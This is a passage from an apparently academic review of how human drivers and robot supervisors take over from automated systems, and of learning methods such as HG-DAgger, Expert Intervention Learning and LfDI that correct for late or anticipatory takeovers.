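Studies of more capable systems have relied on recordings alone. Cadillac's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot both steer and control speed while the driver supervises. *Driver behavior and the use of automation in real-world driving* (Gershon, Seaman and colleagues, 2021) followed 14 Super Cruise drivers for a month each. According to Schwager's summary, drivers initiated 84% of the transfers of control and the system initiated the rest. *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving*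 (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) also found that drivers initiate most transfers with Autopilot.

Most of the transfers by Cadillac drivers were partial. For instance, a driver who changed lanes by hand switched off the automated steering but kept the cruise control. Only 17% (399 cases) went straight from Super Cruise to fully manual driving. Two annotators sorted these by the level of decision involved, classing 56.4% as brief reactions to something in the surroundings, 31.6% as part of a longer-term plan and 11.8% as manoeuvres. These labels don't identify the driver's motive, since a brief reaction to another car may come from fear or from impatience.

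In *Takeover Context Matters*, Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) grouped 739 takeovers by 16 drivers according to how the car moved in the next ten seconds. About 63% involved only small changes in speed and steering. Another 23% involved marked braking from near highway speed, 7% involved strong acceleration, and 4% involved what they called evasive manoeuvres. Takeovers from Autopilot included a further group of 14 sharp right turns.

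The names of these groups can make the takeovers sound more dangerous than the measurements indicate. Evasive manoeuvres happened close behind another car, at average speeds of 12 miles per hour with Super Cruise and 18 with Autopilot. In the Autopilot group the average peak deceleration was 1.62 metres per second squared, about a fifth of what the car in the braking example can reach. Hard braking is also a poor sign that a takeover was urgent. Super Cruise drivers in the braking group peaked at 4.85 metres per second squared, but 42% of them left the highway or reached a smaller road within a minute, on average 14.5 seconds after taking over.

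The timing of those exits also shows how far ahead drivers plan. The reason for the takeover lay several hundred metres down the road, so the car's distance from other vehicles at that moment does little to explain why the driver acted. In interviews that Yang and colleagues cite, Tesla drivers said they switched Autopilot off when it did something unwanted or where they believed it was unsuitable, such as on hills or where lanes merge. Sometimes they were not aware of any reason, which limits studies that rely on drivers' own explanations.

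The sample probably underrepresents brief corrections. Yang and colleagues counted a takeover only if the driver then drove manually for at least ten seconds, so they would have left out cases where a driver touched the brake and immediately switched the system back on. All 16 drivers were men. The researchers also note that critical takeovers are hard to obtain from everyday driving.

### Simulating what the car would have done

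None of these studies shows what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. For some takeovers, the answer is clear from the system's design, since the Porsche system would never have stopped for a red light. An automated test car is supposed to handle traffic lights and other road users by itself, so engineers need a simulation to find out what would have happened. Google and later Waymo ran such simulations for takeovers by their trained test drivers.

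In simulation, an engineer lets the car's software keep driving from the moment of the takeover and checks whether the car touches anything. Once the simulated car leaves the real car's path, the recorded sensor data no longer matches what the simulated car's sensors would detect, so the engineer has to generate new data or give the software a list of objects directly.

Other road users are harder to model. Suppose a test car begins to pull out of a side road and the test driver stops it. Another car is 50 metres from the crossing point, approaching at 20 metres per second. If the test car had kept going, it would have blocked the crossing point from one to four seconds after the takeover. Whether the two cars would have collided depends on what the engineer assumes about the other driver.

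| Assumed behaviour of the other driver | Simulated result |
|---|---|
| Keeps the recorded speed | Contact at 20 m/s |
| Brakes at 8 m/s² after 1 second | Stops 5 m short |
| Brakes at 8 m/s² after 1.5 seconds | Contact at 9 m/s |
| Brakes at 5 m/s² after 1 second | Contact at 10 m/s |

The simplest method is to let everyone else follow their recorded paths, as in the first row. But the other driver kept going in the recording because the test car had stopped. When that path is replayed, the other driver can't react to the simulated car, so the simulation overstates the number of collisions. Replay can also understate it. If the other driver slowed down because the test car stopped abruptly, the simulated car gets a gap that existed only because of the takeover.

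A model of how people react avoids both errors, but changing the assumed reaction time by half a second changes the answer in this example. Human reaction times vary by more than that, so the result for one takeover should be a probability of contact, which the engineer can estimate by repeating the simulation with many plausible reactions. The average over all takeovers still depends on whether the range of reactions is realistic, particularly at the slow end.

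The share of takeovers that end in simulated contact also depends on how readily the test drivers take over. Suppose two companies use the same software on the same roads, and each fleet would have had ten collisions without drivers. One company tells its drivers to act at the first doubt, and they take over 200 times. The other tells them to wait a little, and they take over 50 times. If the drivers prevent all ten collisions in both fleets, the share is 5% in the first and 20% in the second. The first company would also report four times as many *disengagements*, the industry's term for switching off the automation, although its software is no worse. Simulated contacts per mile would be the same for both, so that figure is the better measure of the software, provided the drivers prevent nearly all collisions.

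For the same reason, a low share of simulated contacts does not show that the drivers were too nervous. A test driver cannot see what the software is about to do. If one approach in twenty would end in a crash, and all twenty look alike from the driver's seat, then it is sensible to take over every time, even though nineteen of those takeovers will turn out to have been unneeded.

The simulation also doesn't show why the driver acted. A driver may take over to let an ambulance pass and happen to prevent a collision with a cyclist they had not seen. The engineer would count the takeover as needed and might wrongly infer that the driver had seen the cyclist and judged the distance. Asking test drivers for their reasons and simulating the same takeovers would show how often fear and real danger coincide. Neither the commuter study nor the recordings of Autopilot and Super Cruise combined the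 two methods.

### Dangers that nobody noticed

A driver who misses a danger doesn't take over, so there is no takeover to explain or simulate. One large study of Autopilot appears to show that such misses are rare. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, the MIT researcher Lex Fridman and colleagues examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and marked 8,729 (46%) as "tricky situations". According to a news summary, Slashdot's *MIT Study*, which gives a slightly lower count of 8,682, drivers anticipated 90.6% of these situations and prevented them from developing, and responded quickly to another 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% were classed as "other", and there were no slow responses or missed detections.

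On these figures, only about 2% of all disengagements were quick responses to a problem that had already developed. About twenty times as many were anticipatory. If that ratio holds more widely, most safety-related takeovers in a field log happen before the vehicle reaches a dangerous state, and few happen near the true boundary of the safe set.

The absence of missed dangers is much weaker evidence, because the researchers looked for tricky situations around disengagements. If a driver failed to notice a hazard and Autopilot stayed on, the sample would not include the episode. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* argued that the study fell well short of showing that worries about Autopilot were unfounded, and pointed to the concerns US accident investigators raised after Tesla driver Josh Brown's fatal crash.

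Even a perfect search could not have ruled out that drivers sometimes miss dangers. The cars covered about 112,500 miles on Autopilot. If misses are independent events and none occurred in that distance, the upper 95% confidence limit on their rate is still one in every 37,500 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 12,500 miles a year on Autopilot would miss a danger every three years on average.

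Drivers can miss dangers when they look away from the road. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, based on 290 non-critical disengagements by drivers, reports that drivers looked away for longer with Autopilot on than off. Their most frequent glances were down or toward the centre console, for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 60 metres in two seconds. To count the dangers that drivers miss, researchers would have to review a random sample of ordinary driving, including the hours in which nobody touched the controls.

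## Learning methods that correct for late takeovers

An engineer can use takeovers to train a robot without first working out where its safe boundary lies. The simplest way is for the robot to copy what supervisors do after they take over. HG-DAgger, a widely used method, does this and discards everything the robot did before the takeover. If takeovers come late, the robot may learn only part of what it should. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that veers off its path toward a tree. If the supervisor acts just before the crash, the robot learns to steer away from trees, but it may not learn to stay on the path.

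*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can continue indefinitely. In its example, a robot can turn left or right, and turning left leads to a place where the supervisor always takes over and turns left again. HG-DAgger learns only from that second turn, so a robot that copies it perfectly has no training error left, even if it keeps mistakenly turning left at the start and the supervisor has to take over every time.

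To stop causing takeovers, the robot has to learn which of its earlier actions led to them. Several methods shift blame from the moment of the recorded takeover to the moments before it. They differ in how much they assume about the delay between the robot's actions and the takeover.

### Spreading blame over recent moments

The idea goes back to TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) as a method for training software agents. A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve of its behaviour and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict this feedback and chooses the action with the best predicted feedback. The person does not take over, but a late key press creates the same difficulty as a late takeover.

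Knox and Stone assume a probability density $f$ for the person's delay. If a step of the task began $t_i$ seconds before the key press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, its share of the credit or blame is

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx,$$

the probability that the person was responding to that step. They tested this on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. The density was flat between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds and zero elsewhere. If a key press comes just as a step ends, that step receives no blame, and the three before it receive 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%.

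The rule assumes that each key press refers to a single step. Knox and Stone accept that this is sometimes wrong, but expect little harm because the blame is spread over several steps. TAMER learns nothing when the trainer presses no key, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention. The same caution makes sense when interpreting runs without a takeover.

Nineteen people trained agents on Mountain Car. On average, their agents did better than a conventional learning algorithm tuned for quick progress. During the first five attempts, they also did better than a version tuned for longer training. The experiment did not compare different delay densities, so we can't tell how much the blame rule contributed.

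No single density over reaction times would fit every takeover, because people take several seconds longer to react to a mild steering fault than to a sharp one. With a density fitted to sharp faults, the first few seconds of a mild fault would get almost no blame for the takeover.

### A fixed window of bad states

*Learning from Interventions*, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, first described Expert Intervention Learning in 2020. The method replaces the density with a fixed window before the takeover and treats the absence of a takeover as approval. It assumes that the supervisor regards some combinations of state and action as good enough, leaves the robot alone while it stays among them, and takes over as soon as it leaves them. This set of combinations resembles the supervisor's safe set described by McPherson and colleagues, except that it covers actions as well as states.

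The robot learns a score $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, where a high score is bad, and always picks the action with the lowest score. Each run adds constraints on the score, with $B$ as the threshold:

- Before the window, the robot's actions must have $Q \le B$.
- Inside the window, they must have $Q > B$.
- After the takeover, the supervisor's action must score lower than every alternative.

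In reinforcement learning, a value function normally adds up future rewards. Here $Q$ only has to satisfy the constraints, so the robot learns the line between good enough and bad without learning how good or bad anything is. Training replaces each constraint with a penalty proportional to the violation. As printed, all the penalties are zero if $Q$ equals $B$ everywhere, so an implementation needs to rule that solution out, for example with a margin on either side of $B$.

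Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a tenth-scale race car whose planner looked 15 steps, or about 3 metres, ahead. They labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. Human reaction time, which they considered much shorter, had little to do with this choice. The planner had usually been steering towards a bad state for about 15 steps before the car reached it, so the window mainly covers the delay between the robot's mistake and visible trouble.

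With Expert Intervention Learning and a human supervisor, the car learned to take a sharp right turn without collisions after 1,120 steps of driving, 311 of them by the supervisor. HG-DAgger needed only 560 steps, 223 of them by the supervisor, but the resulting car weaved. Its steering had a jerkiness of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human driver. In this test, learning from the time before the takeover made the driving smoother but did not help the car learn to avoid collisions sooner. In simulation, Expert Intervention Learning did better than HG-DAgger for the same amount of data.

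In the simulation, supervisors could also be too strict. A strict supervisor uses up effort and keeps the robot from making mistakes it could learn from, while a very lenient one teaches it almost nothing. Inconsistency caused more lasting harm. In a car-racing game, a simulated supervisor gave very different scores to states that looked alike, and both methods stopped improving early. Human supervisors are also inconsistent and may well have a similar effect.

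### Rewriting the moments before a takeover

Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, include the supervisor's delay in the takeover rule. The supervisor takes over if the risk of a catastrophe looked too high $k^*$ steps earlier. In a sequence of images from their driving simulator, the car has left its lane in the first image, but the supervisor doesn't take over until the fourth.

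Because $k^*$ is unknown, the method, called backtracking, assumes that the robot's action was still right $M$ steps before the takeover. It then replaces the actions in between with a gradual transition to the supervisor's action. Suppose $M = 4$, the car was steering straight four steps before the takeover, and the supervisor turned the wheel to 0.6 of its full range. The rewritten steering for the three steps in between is 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45.

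Backtracking assumes more than labeling a window of states as bad, because it also specifies what the robot should have done. It changes the recorded actions but not the recorded states. If the car had begun to steer earlier, it would not have reached the positions where the rewritten record shows it steering harder. The rewritten actions together don't describe a drive that could have happened, though each may be sensible for its own state.

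Bi and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect of the delay. One network predicts where the car should be $k$ steps later, and another chooses the actions to get there. By then the supervisor has usually brought the car back on course, so a late takeover corrupts the actions more than the destination. Of the horizons they tried, from 0.25 to 3.75 seconds, 1.25 seconds worked best. With a longer horizon, the second network could no longer produce the actions needed to reach the destination.

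Combining both techniques let the car drive longest and farthest between takeovers. These measures also depend on the supervisor, since a supervisor who comes to trust the car will take over less. Bi and colleagues call their approximation heuristic and hope to find a more principled one.

In their 2026 simulator study, Schwager and colleagues drew on both the bad window and backtracking to adjust a car's speed at particular places on a road. If a driver used a pedal from position $d_0$ to position $d_n$, the algorithm moves each recorded position $d_i$ back to

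$$d_i' = d_i - 0.5\,(d_n - d_i).$$

The algorithm moves the start of each takeover back by half the takeover's length and leaves the end where it was. The researchers capped this shift at the distance the car covers in three seconds and reduced it near sharp curves. At constant speed, a two-second press on the accelerator is treated as starting one second earlier, and any press longer than six seconds as starting three seconds earlier. The algorithm then averages the driver's speed with the system's own, because the researchers assumed that drivers overreact.

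The formula implies that the longer drivers intervened, the later they had started. There is no obvious reason for this, since a long press may only mean that the driver wanted to go faster over a long stretch of road. The researchers chose the factor of 0.5 after looking at data from earlier trials.

Forty-three people drove a 4.5-kilometre rural road in the simulator, first with the original system and then with one that updated its speeds after every drive. The share of time drivers spent correcting the system fell from 54.68% to 22.97%, and 40 of the 43 rated the adaptive system's speeds as better. But the backward stretch may have contributed little to this. Time spent using the pedals fell from 22.32% to 12.04%, while time with an adjusted set speed, which the adaptive system copied without stretching, fell much further, from 39.76% to 12.42%. The counting method also favoured the adaptive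 system. With the original system, an adjustment counted for as long as it was active, but with the adaptive one, only new adjustments counted.

All the drivers used the original system first, so practice may also have contributed. The study had no version that learned from takeovers without moving them back, so it could not show whether moving them back helped. The results also provide no evidence about danger, because the road contained no situation that the system was not designed to handle. The algorithm therefore treated every takeover as a preference, including accidental ones, which the drivers who made them found hard to undo.

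### Asking supervisors how late they were

These methods apply the same rule to every takeover. Learning from Delayed Interventions, or LfDI, the method of Zhu and colleagues, uses a report from the supervisor about each one. It assumes that supervisors attach a cost $c^*$ to everything the robot does and take over when the total for the last $w$ steps exceeds their tolerance $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i, a_i) > \alpha.$$

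A single large error can exceed the tolerance immediately, while small errors have to add up first. The supervisor reports the tolerance as one of four grades, either after a takeover or after all the data has been collected.

| Grade | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown or a small deviation |
| 2 | A serious mistake that would lead to a crash within 10 steps, a substantial slowdown, or a missed chance to finish the task |
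| 3 | A critical state in which the run will end unless the supervisor acts immediately |
| 4 | The robot has crashed, or the supervisor has taken control too late to save the run |

The grades describe how bad things had become, and only grade 2 mentions a time.

LfDI uses the grades to determine which stretches of driving it can compare. Suppose one stretch ended in a takeover at tolerance $\alpha_i$, and another passed without a takeover at tolerance $\alpha_j$. The first must have had a cost above $\alpha_i$, and the second a cost of at most $\alpha_j$. If $\alpha_i$ is at least as large as $\alpha_j$, the first stretch had the higher cost. The method doesn't compare a takeover at grade 1 with a stretch that passed without one at grade 3, because the more tolerant supervisor may have let worse driving pass.

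When a stretch of driving has no takeover to grade, its tolerance presumably comes from the target the researchers set for each run and raised as the robot improved. If the supervisor was less attentive than the target implied, LfDI may give dangerous driving too low a penalty.

From these comparisons, the method learns its own cost function $c$. If $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the total learned costs of two stretches, the model gives the probability that the first is worse as

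$$P = \frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i} + e^{C_j}}.$$

Only the difference between the totals matters. Adding the same amount to the cost of every step would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't establish which actions cost nothing. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a second loss for states in which the supervisor was driving. They add a random error $\epsilon$ to the supervisor's action $a^*$ and train the cost to match the size of the error:

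$$\left(c(s, a^* + \epsilon) - \lVert\epsilon\rVert\right)^2.$$

This sets the cost to zero for the supervisor's action and increases it with distance from that action. Finally, the robot learns to keep its cost low in all states and to copy the supervisor in those where the supervisor drove.

People supervised the robot in three simulated driving tasks. A run terminated when the car hit another vehicle, left the road or drove on the wrong side. The table gives the share of post-training runs that terminated.

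| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 0.34 | 0.236 | 0.399 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.362 | 0.449 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 1.00 | 0.299 | 0.438 |
| Anchoring loss without comparisons | 0.84 | 0.401 | 0.453 |
| Anchoring loss with separately collected comparisons | 0.83 | 0.319 | 0.455 |

LfDI had the fewest terminations on all three tasks, but its lead was large only on the highway, where it learned from more than 2,200 takeovers. On the other two tasks, it beat the next-best method by about one standard deviation. It completed the roundabout in 72% of runs, compared with 61% for HG-DAgger, and the two methods completed the intersection about equally often.

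Part of the highway result comes from extra data. LfDI also learned from runs without a supervisor, in which every termination automatically received grade 4. Without those runs its termination rate was 0.50, which is probably the fairer figure to compare with HG-DAgger's 0.85. The supervisors' reports also helped, since the rate rose from 0.34 to 0.58 when the target tolerance for each run replaced the reported grade. Without the anchoring loss, the termination rate was 0.99.

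Spencer and colleagues expected a badly chosen window to make their method gradually more like HG-DAgger. On the highway it did worse than that, terminating in every run. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the method treating the absence of a takeover as approval. When supervisors are late, much of the driving they let pass is bad, so the learned cost becomes too optimistic. Zhu and colleagues tried windows of 5 and 30 steps. Labelling everything outside the 5-step window as good worked poorly, and so did labelling all 30 steps of the longer window as bad. The version they kept labelled driving as good only if it fell outside the 30-step window.

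They also measured the effect of delay separately, using a simulated humanoid robot that is too complex for people to control. A program supervised it, measuring error as the squared difference between the robot's action and an expert's. They trained HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size, with low, average and high delay. Its termination figures, on a different scale from the driving tasks, were 2.14, 4.33 and 6.69 respectively. LfDI reached 3.99 with the high-delay data. Its correction therefore helped about as much as reducing the delay from high to average, but HG-DAgger, the simpler method, still did better when takeovers were prompt.

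Even this result may overstate LfDI's performance, because the simulated supervisor followed the accumulated-cost rule that the method assumes. "High delay" here also means that the supervisor tolerated more error, with no lag in its response. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) added a fixed lag to simulated takeovers. The lag harmed a method that learns only to avoid takeovers, but not one that also uses the robot's earlier behaviour.

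### Where the corrected boundary ends up

An engineer who wants a safety boundary has to know where these corrections put it. In the braking example, the supervisor decides to act 20 metres before the true edge and takes over 0.8 seconds later. If the engineer moves every takeover back by $\delta$ seconds, the estimated boundary lies

$$20 - 0.8v + \delta v$$

metres before the true edge at speed $v$.

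| Speed (m/s) | No correction | Back 0.5 s | Back 0.8 s | Back 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +12 | +17 | +20 | +32 |
| 20 | +4 | +14 | +20 | +44 |
| 30 | −4 | +11 | +20 | +56 |

At 20 metres per second, a half-second window is too short because it leaves 6 metres of road labelled good where the supervisor had already decided to act. A two-second window is too long and labels 24 metres of road bad even though the supervisor was content there.

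A correction of exactly 0.8 seconds puts the boundary at the comfort edge, 20 metres before the true edge, at every speed. This fixes the error that made the boundary unsafe at 30 metres per second. At the two lower speeds, however, the uncorrected takeovers were closer to the true edge than the corrected boundary is. Correcting for latency can show where the supervisor wanted to act, but it does not remove the comfort margin.

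Contradictory labels can move the boundary too. Suppose the car sometimes brakes by itself and sometimes needs a takeover, so the same approach speed and distance are labelled good on some runs and bad on others. With equal margins and penalties on either side of $B$, and a flexible enough score, the boundary would fall where half the labels are bad. If the engineer adds more runs in which the car brakes by itself, the boundary moves toward the truck, although neither the supervisor nor the braking system has changed.

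All these methods also assume that the takeover came after the trouble began. TAMER's density gives no weight to future events, the windows extend only backwards, and even the lowest grade in LfDI describes a mistake that has already happened. None of them can represent an anticipatory takeover. The commuter who braked gently for a red light took over 37 metres before the last point at which the car could have stopped. Dating that takeover one second earlier would add 14 metres to the error. Most safety takeovers in the Autopilot recordings that Fridman and colleagues examined were also anticipatory, so correcting for lateness would move them farther from the true edge too.

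The grades in LfDI don't locate the comfort edge either. Two supervisors might both take over at grade 3, one because they were relaxed and chose to wait that long, the other because they looked away, though they would have preferred to act 20 metres earlier. Their comfort edges are 20 metres apart, but LfDI receives the same report from both.

LfDI uses the grades only to rank costs, but their wording also contains some information about the human edge. A supervisor who reports grade 3 believes there was barely time to prevent a failure, and a failed rescue at grade 4 shows that the supervisor acted too late. An engineer could treat these reports as rough estimates of how much margin was left, though they would still depend on the supervisor's skill and understanding of the machine.

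These studies mostly measured how well the robot performed, so it is hard to tell how large the remaining boundary errors are. Knox and Stone measured the time to reach the goal, Bi and colleagues measured the distance between takeovers, and Zhu and colleagues counted terminations. A robot that stays 20 metres farther from danger than necessary will also crash less, so the crash rate can be low even if the boundary is badly misplaced.

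Researchers could measure the error in simulation. Spencer and colleagues' simulated supervisor took over at a known threshold, so they could have compared the learned boundary with the supervisor's own. For a simulated car with known dynamics, researchers could also compute the true edge of the safe set, delay the takeovers by different amounts, and record how far the learned boundary lies from both the supervisor's boundary and the true edge.

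## Models of the decision to take over, tested on real and simulated people

Methods that correct for late takeovers rely on assumptions about when supervisors act. They are often tested on simulated supervisors that follow the same assumptions, though real people may not. Researchers have proposed at least four other takeover models for robot learning, based on the robot's uncertainty, the value of its next action, what the person expects it to do, and its recent progress. Two of the four have been compared directly on records of real takeovers, and both predicted those takeovers poorly.

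### Doubt, value and expectation

The oldest of the four comes from the paper that introduced HG-DAgger, the method that copies what supervisors do after they take over. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, assume that the supervisor has a permitted set of states and takes over when the robot leaves it. The robot cannot observe that set, so they look for something it can measure. They train several neural networks on the same data and have each one propose a steering angle and a speed. The robot's *doubt* is the amount by which the proposals differ:

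$$d = \lVert \operatorname{diag}(C) \rVert_2,$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the proposals. The system logs the doubt at each takeover. The threshold is the average over the last quarter of the takeovers, when the robot most resembles its finished version, and the estimated permitted set contains every state with doubt at or below it.

The threshold separated easier states from harder ones. Kelly and colleagues started a simulated car at 4 to 5 metres per second, close behind parked cars. The car had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started from states inside the estimated set, and 7.5 when it started from states outside the set.

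But doubt measures how unfamiliar a state is to the robot, so the estimated set can grow with more training even if the car and the supervisor stay the same. Because the threshold is an average, roughly half of the takeovers behind it probably happened in states inside the estimated set. Kelly and colleagues also compared the estimated set with a map of free road on 40 random layouts and found that the learned threshold was close to the best possible one. They point out that free road includes places where a collision is already inevitable, so the comparison was with the edge where collisions occur rather than the true edge of the safe set.

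Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, model the supervisor as comparing actions. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following some fixed policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. In their simulations, the supervisor probably takes over if their own action would be better than the robot's by more than $\delta$:

$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } Q(s, a_{\text{person}}) > Q(s, a_{\text{robot}}) + \delta, \\ 1 - \beta & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

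The braking example shows where this rule would place takeovers. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. An outcome is worth 1 if the car avoids the truck and 0 if it doesn't, and the value function assumes ideal braking from the next step on. Until the car is within 2 metres of the true edge, carrying on for one more step has the same value as braking now, because the car can still brake a step later. Within those last 2 metres, only braking now avoids the truck. Beyond the edge, the values are equal again because both actions end in a crash. The simulated supervisor therefore has no comfort margin. If the value function instead assumes a driver who brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the values first differ about 100 metres from the truck. The rule therefore places takeovers at the edge for whichever driver the value function assumes.

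It also produces many takeovers for no reason. Luo and colleagues typically set $\beta$ to 0.95, which leaves a 5% chance of a takeover at every step even if the robot acts perfectly. Over fifty steps, or five seconds on their real robot, the chance of at least one such takeover is 92%.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may not represent real people well, so they also had an operator supervise a real robot arm. After six rounds of training, the arm could fit a peg into a tight hole with a 100% success rate. This shows that the learning method can use that operator's takeovers, but they did not check whether the rule would have predicted them. Successful learning is also a weak test of a takeover model, because robots can sometimes learn from takeovers that don't follow the model. A simulated hopping robot scored 109 on average when takeovers followed the rule and still scored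 91 when they were random. Random takeovers did more harm in a pen-turning task, where they cut the success rate from 78% to 35%.

A person beside a robot usually has to decide before seeing its next action. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, therefore replace the robot's actual action with what the person expects it to do. They give the example of a robot moving quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a counter. An observer who expects it to hit the jar will probably take over, but is less likely to do so if the jar is plastic. With $\hat\pi$ for the person's mental picture of the robot's policy, the probability of a takeover is

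$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{Q(s, a_{\text{person}}) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}\,[Q(s, a')] - c}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which makes this a probit model. The constant $c$ represents the effort of taking over, and $\sigma$ sets how gradually the probability rises.

This is the only one of the four models with an explicit term for what the supervisor expects, so it can represent some anticipatory takeovers, but the expectation covers only the next action. A commuter who brakes for a red light foresees what the car will do several seconds later, and one more step at the same speed makes almost no difference if an ideal driver takes over afterwards.

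Expectation and effort are also hard to separate. A person who expects the robot's actions to be worse by 10 units of value takes over as often as a person who finds taking over 10 units less effort. Korkmaz and Bıyık set the effort term $c$ by hand for each task, so it doesn't measure anyone's actual effort. On their real robot, $c$ was 70 and $\sigma$ was 100, which gives a 24% chance of a takeover at every step even when the person expects the robot to do as well as they would.

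In a study with 10 participants, the model predicted takeovers better than either a rule that always predicted no takeover or a neural network trained on earlier rounds. Before each experiment, participants watched three runs to learn what the robot could do, which helped to satisfy the model's assumption that their mental picture was accurate. Korkmaz and Bıyık list as a further limitation that the model considers only the current state, whereas people may watch for a while to see whether the robot recovers.

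### Eight people and three tasks

The largest test of these ideas on real takeovers suggests that recent history matters. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recruited eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each person supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks that involved picking up, placing or assembling objects. The 24 runs contained about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 transitions, each a single step from one state to the next.

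The researchers judged the robot's behaviour using the value function of a separate reference policy trained for each task. They first divided the value of the robot's action by the value of the best action available. This ratio was nearly the same at takeovers as at other times, probably because, as the braking example suggests, a robot can usually make up for one bad step if it acts perfectly afterwards.

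The change in value over several steps distinguished takeovers better. Takeovers tended to follow a plateau or a fall in $V(s)$, the value of the state under the reference policy. In the progress model, the probability of a takeover therefore depends on $\Delta V$, the change in value over the last $k$ steps:

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \beta + (\alpha - \beta)\,\mathbf{1}[\Delta V < \delta].$$

The last factor is 1 when the change is below the threshold $\delta$ and 0 otherwise, so the probability is $\alpha$ after poor progress and $\beta$ the rest of the time.

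The model fit best with a window of $k = 9$ steps and a threshold of $\delta = -0.158$. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared it on held-out data with a value-gap model like that of Luo and colleagues, and with random guesses made at the human takeover rate. In the table, precision is the share of predicted takeovers that were real, and recall is the share of real takeovers that the model predicted. The precision of the random guesses implies that people took over at about 8.4% of the steps, and the last two columns come from that figure.

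| Model | Precision | Recall | Predicted takeovers per 1,000 steps | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.175 | 0.606 | 290 | 51 |
| Value gap | 0.114 | 0.449 | 331 | 38 |
| Random | 0.084 | 0.084 | 84 | 7 |

The progress model is clearly the best of the three, with an F1-score of 0.27, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted were wrong, and it missed two in five real ones. The value-gap model scored 0.18, little better than the 0.15 from predicting a takeover at every step. The researchers describe choosing $k$ and $\delta$ on held-out data too, so the progress model's lead may be slightly exaggerated.

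Teegavarapu and colleagues asked participants to take over when the robot was failing or making too little progress. This instruction probably contributed to the finding that poor progress predicted takeovers. The tasks also involved no danger, so the study provides little evidence about when people would take over from a machine that might hurt someone.

People do seem to notice stalling elsewhere. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), participants who supervised a physical robot reported mainly watching for it to stop, slow down or return to places it had already explored. But the fitted threshold in the manipulation study doesn't quite describe stalling. A robot that stands still has a change in value of zero, which is above −0.158, so it counts as normal progress in the model. Only a robot that loses ground can cross the threshold, and only if it is close enough to the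 goal. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a state more than about 184 steps from success has a value below 0.158, so its value cannot fall by that much.

To describe takeovers for safety, a progress rule would need another change, so that the supervisor also responds to how much of the safety margin is left. In the braking example, the safety value is the distance left before the true edge. At a constant 20 metres per second, it falls by 20 metres every second, whether the car is 300 metres from the truck or 30. A rule based only on this rate would trigger at the start of the approach or not at all.

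Teegavarapu and colleagues built the progress model mainly to compare learning algorithms in simulation, and it worked well for that. Four people supervised robots that were learning with six algorithms, and simulated supervisors using the progress model produced the same ranking of the algorithms as the human supervisors did. An engineer can therefore use a model to choose between algorithms even if it gets most individual takeovers wrong, but locating the boundary of a safe set requires a model that gets individual takeovers right.

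The recordings also show that people were often clumsy after taking over. In 83% of the stretches under human control, they made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and in 30% they moved further from the goal. If people are equally clumsy in dangerous situations, a failed rescue is poor evidence that the robot had crossed the true boundary of the safe set.

Other instructions could produce the opposite pattern of takeovers. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of takeovers strongly affected how well robots learned, and therefore gave operators a written procedure. They were to control the robot throughout the first three to five attempts. After that, if it went badly off course, they were to leave it alone until time ran out, and to step in again only after five failed attempts in a row. If operators followed these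 rules, the log would contain no takeovers during the robot's worst behaviour. In practice they could not follow the rules strictly, so the takeovers in the log would reflect both the procedure and their own judgement.

### What a lax supervisor leaves undecided

Some learning methods don't need a detailed takeover model because they train the robot to avoid takeovers. Luo and colleagues do this by giving a penalty of 1 for the step before each takeover and no other reward. The geometric analysis by Pronovost and colleagues shows how much such a robot can learn about what its supervisor wants.

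They describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. Together, the frequencies that all possible policies can produce form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. If $d(s,a)$ is the frequency of an action in a state and $\phi(s,a)$ is the chance that it prompts a takeover, the overall takeover rate is

$$I(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

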